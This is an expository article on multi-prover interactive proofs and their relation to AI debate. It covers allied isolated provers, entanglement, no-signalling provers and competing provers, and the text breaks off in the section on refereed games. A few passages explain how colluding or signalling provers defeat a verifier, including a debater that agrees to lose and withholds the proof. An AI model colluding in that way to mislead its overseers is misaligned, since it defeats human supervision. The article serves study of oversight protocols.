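# Multi-prover interactive proofs and debate: how a second prover can make verification more reliable

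## Interactive proofs and the two uses of a second prover

In an interactive proof, a computer of limited power, called the verifier, checks a claim by exchanging messages with a stronger party it has no reason to trust, called the prover. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the standard definition, which the three first presented in 1985. László Babai independently developed a close variant.

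In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson added a second prover allied with the first and had the verifier question the two separately. Other researchers made the second prover an opponent who gains by exposing the first one's errors. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this second design, which they called debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Both designs aim to make a weak verifier more reliable than it would be with one prover, but they depend on quite different assumptions about how the provers behave.

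### One prover, one verifier

The simplest proof is a written one. To prove that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no two neighbouring countries match, a prover can write out such a colouring. A verifier can then check it border by border, even if finding it took enormous effort. Goldwasser and colleagues also let the verifier flip coins and ask a series of questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson observe in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that a verifier without coins can check nothing beyond what a written proof would show, because the prover could foresee every question and write down the whole exchange in advance.

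Two conditions define a proof system. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP*=RE*, use the common thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3. With $V$ for the verifier, $P$ for the honest prover and $P^*$ for an arbitrary one:

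- if the claim is true, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts when talking to } P] \ge 2/3$;
- if the claim is false, $\Pr[V \text{ accepts when talking to } P^*] \le 1/3$ for every $P^*$.

The exact thresholds hardly matter, because the verifier can run the protocol many times and take the majority result. Completeness concerns one honest prover, while soundness must hold for every possible prover, including those with unlimited computing power. The words "for every" are important because they mean the verifier needs to trust only its own random coin flips.

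The standard example is graph non-isomorphism, for which Goldreich and colleagues found the protocol. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover writes down the relabelling. Nobody knows a similarly short written proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, and *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes the existence of such proofs as an open question. The interactive protocol avoids the need for one.

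1. The verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs and keeps the result secret.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover replies with the graph it believes the verifier picked.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the reply matches the coin.

Let the first graph be a hexagon and the second a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but no relabelling turns one into the other. The prover only has to look at whether the shuffled graph is in one piece, and it answers correctly every time. Now suppose the claim is false: both graphs are hexagons and differ only in their labels. A shuffled hexagon is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover's message contains no trace of the coin and computing power is of no use. The prover passes a round with probability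 exactly 1/2. Over twenty rounds with fresh coins that falls to $1/2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576, while an honest prover with a true claim still passes all twenty. (With six points the verifier could of course settle the matter alone. The protocol is meant for graphs too large for that.)

This protocol fails if the prover can see the coin, but interactive proofs in general don't need secret coins. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that every interactive proof has a counterpart, at most two messages longer, in which the prover sees all of the verifier's coin flips.

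Completeness also assumes that the prover can do its part, which may not hold in practice. Shu and colleagues tested ten language models as provers on 100 tasks, always with true claims. Of the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions, which include graph non-isomorphism, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 21 on average and GPT-5.6 Terra about 9. Sol failed eight tasks for which it had found a correct method, so part of the difficulty was carrying out the protocol.

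### What a verifier can check

Complexity theorists describe a proof system's power by the class of problems whose answers it can verify. Five classes come up repeatedly, each containing the one before it. Here $n$ is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

- P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. This is the usual stand-in for "feasible".
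- NP: problems where every "yes" has a written proof of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time, as with the map colouring.
- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is working out which player can force a win in a game that must end within a polynomial number of moves.
- EXP: problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, roughly $2^n$ steps or $2$ to some fixed power of $n$.
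- NEXP: problems where every "yes" has a written proof that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time.

Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP and that NP differs from NEXP, using theorems which show that a computer can solve strictly more problems when given exponentially more time. No one has proved that any of the five classes differs from its immediate neighbour, or that PSPACE differs from NEXP, which is two steps above it. Theorists do believe that PSPACE and NEXP differ.

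Statements like these need a date because AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, including a proof of the unique games conjecture and a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory. The next day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in a blog post, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), that none of these results brings P versus NP any closer to an answer. Another algorithm, discussed in Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for satisfying logical formulas must be, but beating that bound is still far from achieving polynomial time. On 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*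 (2026), Fortnow still counted P versus NP as open and did not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine".

The uncertainty matters for interactive proofs because a prover is useful only for problems the verifier cannot solve alone. If P equaled PSPACE, the verifier could solve every problem in PSPACE without a prover. Goldreich and colleagues explicitly assume that the two classes differ.

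### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier. In 1990, work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, completed by Shamir, showed that IP equals PSPACE. The proof that PSPACE contains IP is fairly direct. A machine with polynomial memory can compute the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier by exploring the tree of possible conversations branch by branch, averaging over the verifier's coin flips and taking the best reply at each of the prover's turns.

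The other half turns logic into algebra by replacing "x and y" in a logical formula with the product $xy$, and "not x" with $1-x$. The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it also has values elsewhere. For example, "x and not y" becomes $x(1-y)$, which is $-10$ at $x=5$, $y=3$. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of this polynomial over all true-or-false assignments, a sum with exponentially many terms. The verifier checks the claim one variable at a time. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in a single variable, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the previous claim, then replaces the variable with a random number. To pass this check, a prover who began with a false total has to send a false polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the verifier draws its numbers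 from a large enough range, a false claim is very unlikely to go undetected. After the last round, the claim is about a single value of the polynomial, which the verifier computes from the formula itself. Shamir extended the method to formulas with "for all" and "there exists", which can express every problem in PSPACE.

The final step is possible only because the verifier has the formula in front of it.

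### Oracles

An oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can query, at one step per question, without seeing how the answers are produced. A result relativises if it still holds when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Theorists use this idea to find out which proof methods could work. Some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so, as Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), no relativising technique can settle whether P equals NP.

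IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Fortnow and Sipser built an oracle relative to which even coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has a short written proof, is not contained in IP. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the algebra fails because the oracle gives answers only on strings of 0s and 1s. The verifier needs the value of the corresponding polynomial at a random point outside that set, which it cannot compute efficiently from the oracle's answers.

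*Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* says that the Fortnow–Sipser oracle "does not tell us much about interactive proof systems". For ordinary computation that seems right, since the theorem is true despite the oracle result. Human judgment is a different case. Researchers on AI debate model a person's judgment as an oracle because people can answer questions but nobody can write out the procedure they use. A protocol that consults such a judge has to work with the oracle in place, so it cannot use the algebraic method.

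Oracles have also made possible the first proof that two provers can achieve more than one, with no unproved assumptions about complexity classes. MIP is the class of problems that have proofs with several allied provers questioned separately. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that MIP = NEXP, so without an oracle the advantage over one prover depends on the unproved belief that PSPACE and NEXP differ. Fortnow asked in his 1989 thesis whether some oracle separates IP from MIP, and *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one does. The problem it uses is to decide whether two functions, which the parties can only query, have a certain hidden correlation that a quantum computer detects easily. A single prover can barely help, because the verifier's best chance of accepting differs by only an exponentially small amount between typical correlated functions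 and typical random ones. Aaronson and colleagues had already given a protocol with two isolated provers that works for this problem whatever the oracle. The separation holds for an oracle built for the purpose, so it is evidence about what isolation can do in principle, not about any particular judge.

### Allies kept apart and opponents in the same room

Isolated provers are on the same side. They may plan together for as long as they like before the questioning starts, but they cannot communicate after that. Ji and colleagues illustrate how this helps the verifier with a problem about splitting the points of a graph into two groups. Every point has the same number of lines, and either some split puts at least 90% of the lines between the groups or no split puts more than 60% there. The provers claim the former. The verifier picks a line at random and sends each prover one of its endpoints,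 choosing separately for each, so both get the same point half the time. Each prover replies with a group, 0 or 1. The verifier accepts if the replies match when the provers got the same point and differ when they got opposite ends.

If the claim is true, the provers agree on a good split beforehand and pass with probability at least 95%, because they always pass when they get the same point and pass at least 90% of the time when they don't. If the claim is false, they pass with probability at most 90% whatever they plan, so the verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test.

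A single prover given both points can see whether they are the same, reply with equal or unequal bits accordingly, and pass every time on any graph. A prover who sees only one point must choose a camp for it without knowing which point the other was asked about. An isolated prover must give the same reply in any two conversations that look identical from its side, and Bouland and colleagues trace the power of several provers to this constraint. The provers may agree on a lie in advance, since the 90% limit already allows for their best plan, but a single message between them during the questioning would be enough to invalidate the limit.

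Competing provers argue for opposite answers, and only one can win. Each hears everything the other says. Graph non-isomorphism becomes almost trivial in this setting. One prover claims that the graphs are not isomorphic, the other claims that they are, and the verifier asks the second for a relabelling that turns one graph into the other. The second prover wins if its relabelling works, and the first wins otherwise. The verifier uses no randomness and hides nothing from the provers. For longer arguments, Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debate between ideal players lets a polynomial-time judge decide every problem in PSPACE.

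Competing provers are playing a game, so whether the verifier reaches the right answer depends on their strategies. Producing the relabelling, when one exists, is a dominant strategy for the second prover, meaning that it is best whatever the other prover does. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a stable outcome of a game in which one player commits to a strategy first and the others then choose their best responses. A verifier that announces its rule for accepting before the provers decide what to send is in the position of that first player.

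The two arrangements therefore fail in different ways. With isolated provers, soundness holds even if both lie, as long as they cannot communicate. Competing provers may communicate freely, but at least one must be able and willing to argue for the true answer. For example, if two graphs are isomorphic and the second prover has agreed to lose, it withholds the relabelling that would prove this, and the verifier accepts the false claim that the graphs are not isomorphic.

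## Ben-Or and others, 1988: two allied provers questioned apart

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and gives it no other information. For example, a prover might show that three colours are enough for a map without giving away any part of a colouring. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson built such proofs for every problem in NP, on the assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody had proved that such functions exist. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) points out that there were only a few candidates, nearly all from number theory, and that a fast way to reverse them would have made the 1986 result useless for cryptography.

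Evidence also suggested that a single prover could not do without the assumption. The 1986 proofs keep the secret only from a verifier with limited computing power, while a *perfect* zero-knowledge proof keeps it from any verifier. If one prover could give perfect zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level, which theorists think very unlikely. Ben-Or and colleagues therefore added a second prover, and obtained perfect zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP with no assumption about what is hard to compute. In their words, the old assumptions "have been traded for a physical separation between the two provers".

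In their model both provers have unlimited computing power, read the same input and share a tape of random digits that the verifier cannot see. Once the questions start, the provers cannot communicate, and neither sees the other's exchange with the verifier. Completeness and soundness are defined as usual, except that soundness must hold for every pair of dishonest provers. Ben-Or and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects who have "worked long and hard to prepare a joint alibi" and are then questioned by police in separate rooms. The suspects can rehearse their story but cannot anticipate random questions about it. Ben-Or and colleagues also describe a bank customer with two cards, and a cash machine that stops the cards from communicating once they are inside.

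Even the timing of a message could serve as a signal. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund deal with this by fixing the sender, recipient and time of every message in advance.

### Committing to a bit

The 1986 proofs use encryption as a kind of sealed envelope. The prover commits to some bits, the verifier chooses which ones it wants to see, and the prover opens those. The envelope has to hide the bit until then, and the prover must not be able to change it. Ben-Or and colleagues get both properties by having one prover seal the envelope and the other open it:

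1. The verifier flips a coin $c$, which is 0 or 1, and sends the result to the first prover.
2. The first prover reads the next random digit $r$ from the shared tape, which is 0, 1 or 2. To commit to the bit $m$, it sends $E = \sigma_c(r) + m \pmod 3$. Here $\sigma_0$ leaves the digit alone, while $\sigma_1$ swaps 1 and 2 and leaves 0 alone.
3. To open the commitment, the verifier asks the second prover for $r$ and calculates $m = E - \sigma_c(r) \pmod 3$.

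The verifier learns nothing before step 3. The digit $r$ is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so $E$ is too, whichever bit the first prover chose.

To change the bit, the second prover has to guess the coin. Suppose $r = 1$ and the first prover committed to $m = 0$. It sent $E = 1$ if the coin was 0 and $E = 2$ if the coin was 1. If the second prover wants the verifier to read a 1, it has to send the digit 0 if the coin was 0 and the digit 2 if the coin was 1. It never saw the coin, so it guesses right with probability 1/2. After a wrong guess, the verifier's calculation gives 2, which is not a bit. Other values of $r$ and $m$ work the same way. If the first prover commits to the same bit $n$ times, with a fresh coin and digit each time, the chance of changing it unnoticed falls to $1/2^n$. A single prover who did both jobs would know the coin and could open every commitment either way.

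With this tool the provers can show, for instance, that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a loop along its lines that visits every point exactly once. This covers all of NP, because any NP claim can be translated into one of this kind. The first prover shuffles the labels of the graph, then commits to the shuffle and, for every pair of points, to whether a line joins them. The verifier flips another coin. If it lands one way, the second prover opens all the commitments, and the verifier checks that they show the original graph, relabelled. If it lands the other way, the second prover opens only the commitments for the lines of the loop, so the verifier sees a loop but cannot tell where it runs in the original graph. If the graph has no such loop, the provers can prepare for either result, but to pass on both they would have to change a committed bit.

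To prove that the verifier learns nothing, Ben-Or and colleagues describe a program that produces transcripts with exactly the same probabilities as the real conversation, without help from the provers. The program runs the verifier, so it has access to the coin $c$ and can open its fake commitments to whatever values are needed. This part of the proof doesn't require the provers to be isolated, so if they break the rules and talk, the secret stays safe, but the verifier can no longer believe the claim.

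### More provers add nothing

Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that two provers can do whatever a larger number can. To simulate a protocol with $k$ provers, the new verifier flips all of its coins at the start and sends them to the first prover, which writes out the complete conversations that all $k$ provers would have had. The verifier rejects unless this record would have made the original verifier accept. It then picks one of the $k$ provers at random and replays that prover's part with the second prover, one message at a time, comparing the replies with the record.

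The second prover sees only the messages meant for one of the original provers, so it cannot use anything that prover would not have known. If the first prover has forged any of the $k$ conversations, the verifier picks a forged one with probability at least $1/k$. After $k^2$ sequential repetitions, a forger goes undetected with probability at most $(1-1/k)^{k^2}$, which is less than $e^{-k}$.

The paper leaves open whether two provers can prove more than one can. (It also mentions a different way to use several untrusted sources, the "noisy oracle" model of Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, which relies on one of them being honest.)

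### The clause-and-variable game

A simple game makes the advantage of a second prover easy to measure. Take a logical formula made of clauses, each with three variables joined by "or", some of them negated, such as "x or not y or z". The provers claim that some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz (2014), in *AM with Multiple Merlins*, describe the standard test:

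1. The verifier picks a clause at random and asks the first prover for the values of its three variables.
2. It picks one of those three variables at random and asks the second prover for its value.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values satisfy the clause and the two provers agree on the variable they share.

If the claim is true, the provers choose a satisfying assignment beforehand and always pass. Now suppose it is false, and that every assignment violates at least 1/8 of the clauses. The smallest example has the variables x, y and z and eight clauses, one for each way of placing the "nots". Every assignment violates exactly one of the eight. (No formula whose clauses each have three different variables can do better than 1/8. A random assignment violates each clause with probability 1/8, so at least one assignment violates no more than that share.)

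The second prover sees the name of one variable and nothing else. Its replies to all the questions it might get therefore add up to a complete assignment, fixed before the game begins. If the provers choose their strategy at random from the shared tape, the argument applies to each strategy they might draw. That assignment violates at least 1/8 of the clauses. When the verifier picks one of these, the first prover cannot simply repeat the second prover's values, because they fail the clause. It has to change at least one of them, and the verifier asks the second prover about that variable with probability at least 1/3. So the verifier catches the lie with probability at least

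$$\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{24}.$$

In the eight-clause example, the provers can limit the verifier's chance of catching them to exactly this. The second prover always answers "true". The first prover does the same, except that it reports x as false when it gets the clause "not x or not y or not z".

The verifier can improve on its 1 in 24 chance of catching the provers by repeating the game. Over 109 rounds in sequence, the provers escape with probability at most $(23/24)^{109}$, or about 0.97%, and 109 is the fewest rounds that bring this limit below 1%. Adapting to earlier rounds doesn't help the provers, because the limit of 23/24 applies to each round whatever happened before. Babai and colleagues note that in a protocol of this type the provers could even talk to each other between rounds.

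A single prover that sees both questions can pass all 109 rounds on any formula. It chooses values that satisfy the clause it is asked about, then repeats the value of the variable in the other question. A one-bit leak between two provers can be just as bad. In the eight-clause example, the first prover uses the bit to tell the second whether it got the bad clause. If it did, the second answers "false" when asked about x, and the pair always pass.

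The two questions also have to be related. If the verifier chose the variable independently of the clause, the variable would rarely appear in the clause, so the verifier would usually have nothing to compare. Aaronson and colleagues studied protocols in which each prover gets its own independent random question. They proved that with any polynomial number of these isolated provers, the verifier can check only the class of problems it could check by asking one prover a single random question. Using more than one prover can still make verification more efficient. If the verifier asks for about $\sqrt{n}$ random clauses and $\sqrt{n}$ random variables, at least one of the variables will probably appear in one of the clauses, by the birthday paradox.

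The assumption about 1/8 of the clauses also matters, because an ordinary unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates just one clause in a million. The verifier would then catch the lie on average only once in three million rounds. The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, solves this problem by giving an efficient way to rewrite any formula. A satisfiable formula stays satisfiable, but if the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the new clauses. The verifier then catches a lie with probability at least $\varepsilon/3$.

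### A proof too long to read

The argument about the second prover applies well beyond this game. A lone prover can make its tenth answer depend on the first nine questions, whereas the text of a written proof is fixed before the verifier reads any of it. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that isolated provers are equivalent to a written proof that may be exponentially long, from which the verifier reads only the entries it chooses.

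To force the provers to behave like such a proof, the verifier asks the first prover all $N$ of its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover sees only that question, so its possible replies form a fixed table. If the first prover's answers differ from that table anywhere, the verifier detects this with probability at least $1/N$. With $N \times n$ repetitions, the chance that it never detects a difference drops below $e^{-n}$. The clause-and-variable game is the case $N = 3$.

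This equivalence limits what isolated provers can prove. The table is a written proof of exponential length, and a computer can check it in exponential time by running the verifier on every possible sequence of coin flips and counting how often it accepts. So every problem in MIP is in NEXP.

Babai and colleagues proved the converse, that two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true claim in NEXP. They first rewrite the claim as a formula with three-variable clauses. The formula has $2^s$ variables, where $s$ is polynomial in the length of the claim, so the verifier cannot read a whole assignment or list all the clauses, though it can quickly compute any given clause. The provers hold the assignment as a table. Checking clauses at random would not work, because when the claim is false, the assignment might violate only one clause.

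The solution is for the verifier to ask for a much larger table. Each variable has a label of $s$ bits, so the assignment is a function $A$ of $s$ bits. There is exactly one way to extend $A$ to other numbers that is multilinear, meaning linear in each coordinate separately. For example, if $A$ is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, the extension is $x + y - 2xy$, and at $x=5$, $y=3$ it equals $-22$. The assignment satisfies every clause exactly when a certain sum of exponentially many squares equals zero. The verifier checks the sum one variable at a time, as in the proof that IP = PSPACE. In that proof, the verifier finishes by computing a polynomial's value at a random point from the formula. Here the polynomial also involves $A$, so the verifier looks up $A$ at three random points in the larger table.

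Dishonest provers might hold a table that isn't multilinear, so the verifier picks random lines parallel to the axes and checks that the values at several random points on each line change at a constant rate. The hardest part of the paper is the proof that any table likely to pass must agree with some multilinear function almost everywhere. The few wrong entries that can remain do little harm, because the three points the verifier looks up are random and will probably miss them.

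Because MIP = NEXP and NEXP is provably larger than P, two isolated provers can convince a polynomial-time verifier of answers that no polynomial-time algorithm can find alone. Showing the same for a single prover would require a proof that P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has found. Babai and colleagues could not extend the claim to polynomial-time algorithms that flip coins, because nobody had ruled out that such algorithms could solve every problem in NEXP.

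The honest provers need enormous computing power. Exponential time is enough for a claim in EXP. The paper's best upper bound for NEXP is higher, partly because a claim may have many valid written proofs and the two provers have to answer from the same one.

Theorists had expected two provers to be much less powerful. Fortnow and colleagues had built an oracle relative to which isolated provers cannot handle even coNP. The claim they cannot prove is that the oracle answers "yes" on every string of length $n$. The verifier can look up only a few of the $2^n$ strings, so it will almost certainly miss a single exception, and the provers have no way to help it notice. MIP = NEXP therefore does not relativise, for the same reason that IP = PSPACE does not.

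### Asking all the questions at once

Running the clause-and-variable game 109 times takes 109 exchanges. Sending each prover all of its questions in one batch would be quicker. Fortnow and colleagues at first assumed the copies of the game would then behave independently and announced two theorems on that basis, but they later found a counterexample.

The verifier sends a random bit $a$ to the first prover and a random bit $b$ to the second, who reply with bits $c$ and $d$. It accepts if exactly one of the statements "$a$ or $c$ is 1" and "$b$ or $d$ is 1" is true. The best strategy wins half the time. If two independent copies are played at once, the provers can win both more often than the 1/4 they would get by playing each copy separately. Each prover replies with two 0s if both of its bits are 0, and with two 1s otherwise, so that they win or lose both copies together. They win when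 exactly one of them received two 0s, which happens with probability $2 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac34 = 3/8$.

Ran Raz later proved the parallel repetition theorem. If the provers cannot win a game with certainty, their chance of winning $k$ copies at once falls exponentially with $k$. The guaranteed rate can be slow. If the verifier catches a lie with probability $\varepsilon$ in one copy, the bound that Aaronson and colleagues quote is a power of $1-\varepsilon^3$. For $\varepsilon = 1/24$, the base of that power is $1 - 1/13{,}824$, compared with a factor of $23/24$ per round when the rounds run in sequence.

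In a *unique* game, each answer by one prover leaves exactly one acceptable answer for the other. The Unique Games Conjecture is that distinguishing games the provers can nearly always win from games they nearly always lose is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, along with a computer-checkable version. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method.

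### Provers who share entangled particles

A ban on messages does not guarantee that the second prover's answers form a fixed table. Before the questioning starts, the provers could share entangled particles, which can give matching results when measured far apart but cannot be used to send a message. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) showed that this can completely defeat the clause-and-variable game.

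Their example starts from a three-by-three grid of bits in which every row should have an even sum and every column an odd sum. No such grid exists, because the row sums make the total of all nine bits even and the column sums make it odd. Writing each of the six conditions as four clauses gives an unsatisfiable formula with 24 clauses. Some assignments violate only one clause, so the verifier catches provers without entanglement with probability as low as 1/72 per round. It never catches provers who share two suitable pairs of entangled particles. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a measurement. The first prover can make the three measurements in any row or column together, and the results always have the right sum. If the second prover measures one of the same cells, the result always matches the first prover's result for that cell.

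The provers give consistent answers to whichever pair of questions the verifier asks, even though no assignment exists for those answers to come from. Cleve and colleagues point out that this breaks the step in which the second prover forces the first to behave like a written proof, so the original proof that MIP = NEXP also fails.

Other protocols remain sound when the provers are entangled, and Ito and Vidick designed such protocols for all of NEXP. Honest provers can use entanglement too, and *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP\** (2024) notes that the verifier can therefore set them harder tasks. MIP\* is the class of problems that entangled provers can prove. Ji and colleagues showed that it equals RE, the class of problems where every "yes" has a finite proof, of any length, that a computer can check. RE includes the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, called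 the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. If a program does stop, two entangled provers can convince a verifier of this in time polynomial in the length of the program, however long the program runs.

In the proof that MIP\* = RE, the provers take over part of the verifier's work. Instead of sending long random questions, the verifier has the provers generate the questions by measuring their shared particles, and tests them in ways they can pass reliably only by making the right measurements. This makes a long protocol much shorter, and repeating the step lets a fast verifier handle computations of any length. There is no limit on how much entanglement the honest provers may need. According to Cleve and colleagues, earlier results imply that if the provers share only a polynomial amount, the protocol cannot handle problems outside NEXP.

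The original aim of the 1988 paper, zero-knowledge proof, can also be met when the provers share entanglement, since every problem in MIP\* has a perfect zero-knowledge proof with two provers and one round of questions. Parallel repetition took longer to settle. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that entangled provers' chance of winning all of many copies of a game falls at least polynomially as the number of copies grows. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof by one of its models that the chance falls exponentially for every two-prover game. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof starts where his own paper left off, but that he does not yet understand why its approach was a natural one to try.

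### Provers limited only by the ban on messages

A verifier could try to be safe against every strategy that does not amount to sending a message, whatever the physics behind it. In *How to Delegate Computations*, Kalai, Raz and Rothblum (2013) allow a no-signalling prover's answer to depend on the other provers' questions, but require that the probabilities of the answers from any group of provers not change with the questions sent to the rest. Entangled provers satisfy this condition, as would any others that cannot send information faster than light.

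No-signalling provers can always pass the clause-and-variable game. Suppose the clause is "x or y or z". The provers choose at random among the four assignments that make exactly one or all three of the variables true. Each of these satisfies the clause, and each variable is true in exactly two of the four. The first prover reports all three values, and the second reports the value of the variable it was asked about. The second prover's answer is a fair coin flip whatever the clause was, so it reveals nothing about the first prover's question. Negated variables are handled the same way, with "not x" counted as true when x is false. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar strategy for three-colouring a graph and note that no known protocol for NEXP is sound against no-signalling provers.

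A second prover gives the verifier no advantage if the provers are no-signalling. Ito proved that a verifier with two such provers can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same as with a single prover. Kalai and colleagues showed that a larger number of provers raises this to EXP and no further. So the rule that two provers are as useful as any larger number also fails here, unless PSPACE equals EXP.

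This weaker form of isolation is useful in practice because encryption can enforce it on a single computer. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data it cannot read. The verifier encrypts each prover's question with a different key and sends them all to one machine, which computes the answers without decrypting the questions. Aiello and colleagues suggested this method in 2000, but Dwork and colleagues soon showed that it is not secure in general. The encryption prevents each answer from depending on another prover's question in any way the verifier could detect, but it does not rule out subtler correlations. Kalai and colleagues proved that the method is secure if the original protocol is sound against provers who are at least approximately no-signalling.

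For a computation of $t$ steps on an input of length $n$, the machine's work is polynomial in $t$, while the verifier's is only about $n$ times a power of $\log t$. But soundness again depends on an unproved assumption, since a machine that could break the encryption might be able to cheat.

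## Refereed games and refereed delegation: two provers on opposite sides

The idea of competing provers came from the study of games, and the first results predate the definition of interactive proofs.

### Computation as a game

A nondeterministic machine, the kind that theorists use to define NP, can branch into several next steps, and it accepts if at least one branch accepts. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), added a second kind of branching, in which the machine accepts only if every branch does. The computation then becomes a game between two players, one who chooses the next step at the first kind of branch and tries to make the machine accept, and another who chooses at the second kind and tries to make it reject. The machine accepts exactly when the first player can force a win.

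Chandra and colleagues proved that the problems such machines can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE, and the problems they can solve with polynomial memory are exactly those in EXP. In terms of games, PSPACE corresponds to games that end after polynomially many moves, and EXP to games where each position fits in polynomial memory but play may last for exponentially many moves.

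Logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists" are short games. In the statement "for every bit $x$ there is a bit $y$ different from it", one player picks $x$, and the other sees it and picks the opposite. The second player can always win, so the statement is true. The statement "there is a bit $y$ that differs from every bit $x$" reverses the order. The player who picks $y$ goes first and the opponent copies it, so the statement is false.

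*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) describes the same model as an argument before a referee. Two players, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", take turns writing messages. A polynomial-time referee then reads the whole transcript and names the winner.

### One honest source among liars

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) turned the players into sources that a verifier could consult. They presented this work, *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, in 1988, the year of the first protocols with allied provers. In their model, a verifier questions several sources with unlimited computing power. At least one is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which. If most were honest, the verifier could take a majority vote, so the interesting case is when most may be lying. Their example, which anticipates AI debate, is a judge with little time who hears two lawyers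 who both know the case thoroughly.

For problems in NP, the verifier only has to ask every source for a written proof, such as a three-colouring of a map, and check what arrives. If no valid colouring arrives, none exists, because the honest source would have sent one.

The verifier translates a PSPACE question into a game that ends after polynomially many moves, then asks two sources which side can force a win. If they disagree, it makes them play the game against each other. The honest source has picked the side that can force a win, so it wins by playing the right moves. With more than two sources, the verifier eliminates the loser of each match until the remaining sources agree. The verifier flips no coins and needs only the rules of the game. So, unlike the algebraic proof that IP = PSPACE, the protocol still works when applying the rules requires an oracle query.

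Feige and colleagues also handle $n$ sources that answer anonymously. Liars can then back the right side and discredit it with bad moves, and a verifier that followed up every suggested move would soon have exponentially many positions to track. The verifier instead keeps a table of at most $n$ by $n$ positions, all with the same player to move. Each source may choose one column and send a move for every position in it, and the new positions become one row of the next table. The honest source looks for a column in which the player to move can win every position, and sends the winning moves. Every position in the resulting row is lost for the next player. In the following round, any source that chooses a column has to move from one position in that row, and every possible move leads to a position the opponent can win. These new positions form one column of the next table, and the honest source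 chooses that column. Nothing the liars put in the rest of the table can prevent this.

The same method works for a single honest source on a noisy line, where an adversary corrupts most of the messages. The verifier repeats each question until it has almost certainly received at least one uncorrupted answer, then treats the answers as if they came from many anonymous sources.

When all messages are public and the liar hears the honest source before replying, the verifier cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE, even with secret coins. If the verifier instead knew that the honest source always spoke last, it could learn the answer to any question. Each source would send one bit, the verifier would answer "yes" if the bits differed and "no" if they matched, and the honest source would choose its bit to make the answer correct.

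In 1988 theorists doubted that a single prover could handle even coNP, so adding a competing prover seemed to help a great deal. Two years later, the proof that IP = PSPACE showed that one prover can also handle all of PSPACE. Feige and colleagues had left open whether competing provers could go further if the verifier communicated with each in private.

### Private questions

In a refereed game, a verifier exchanges private messages with two competing provers. With enough rounds, the provers can help the verifier decide harder problems. Feige and Kilian published the exact results in 1997, and *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) states them.

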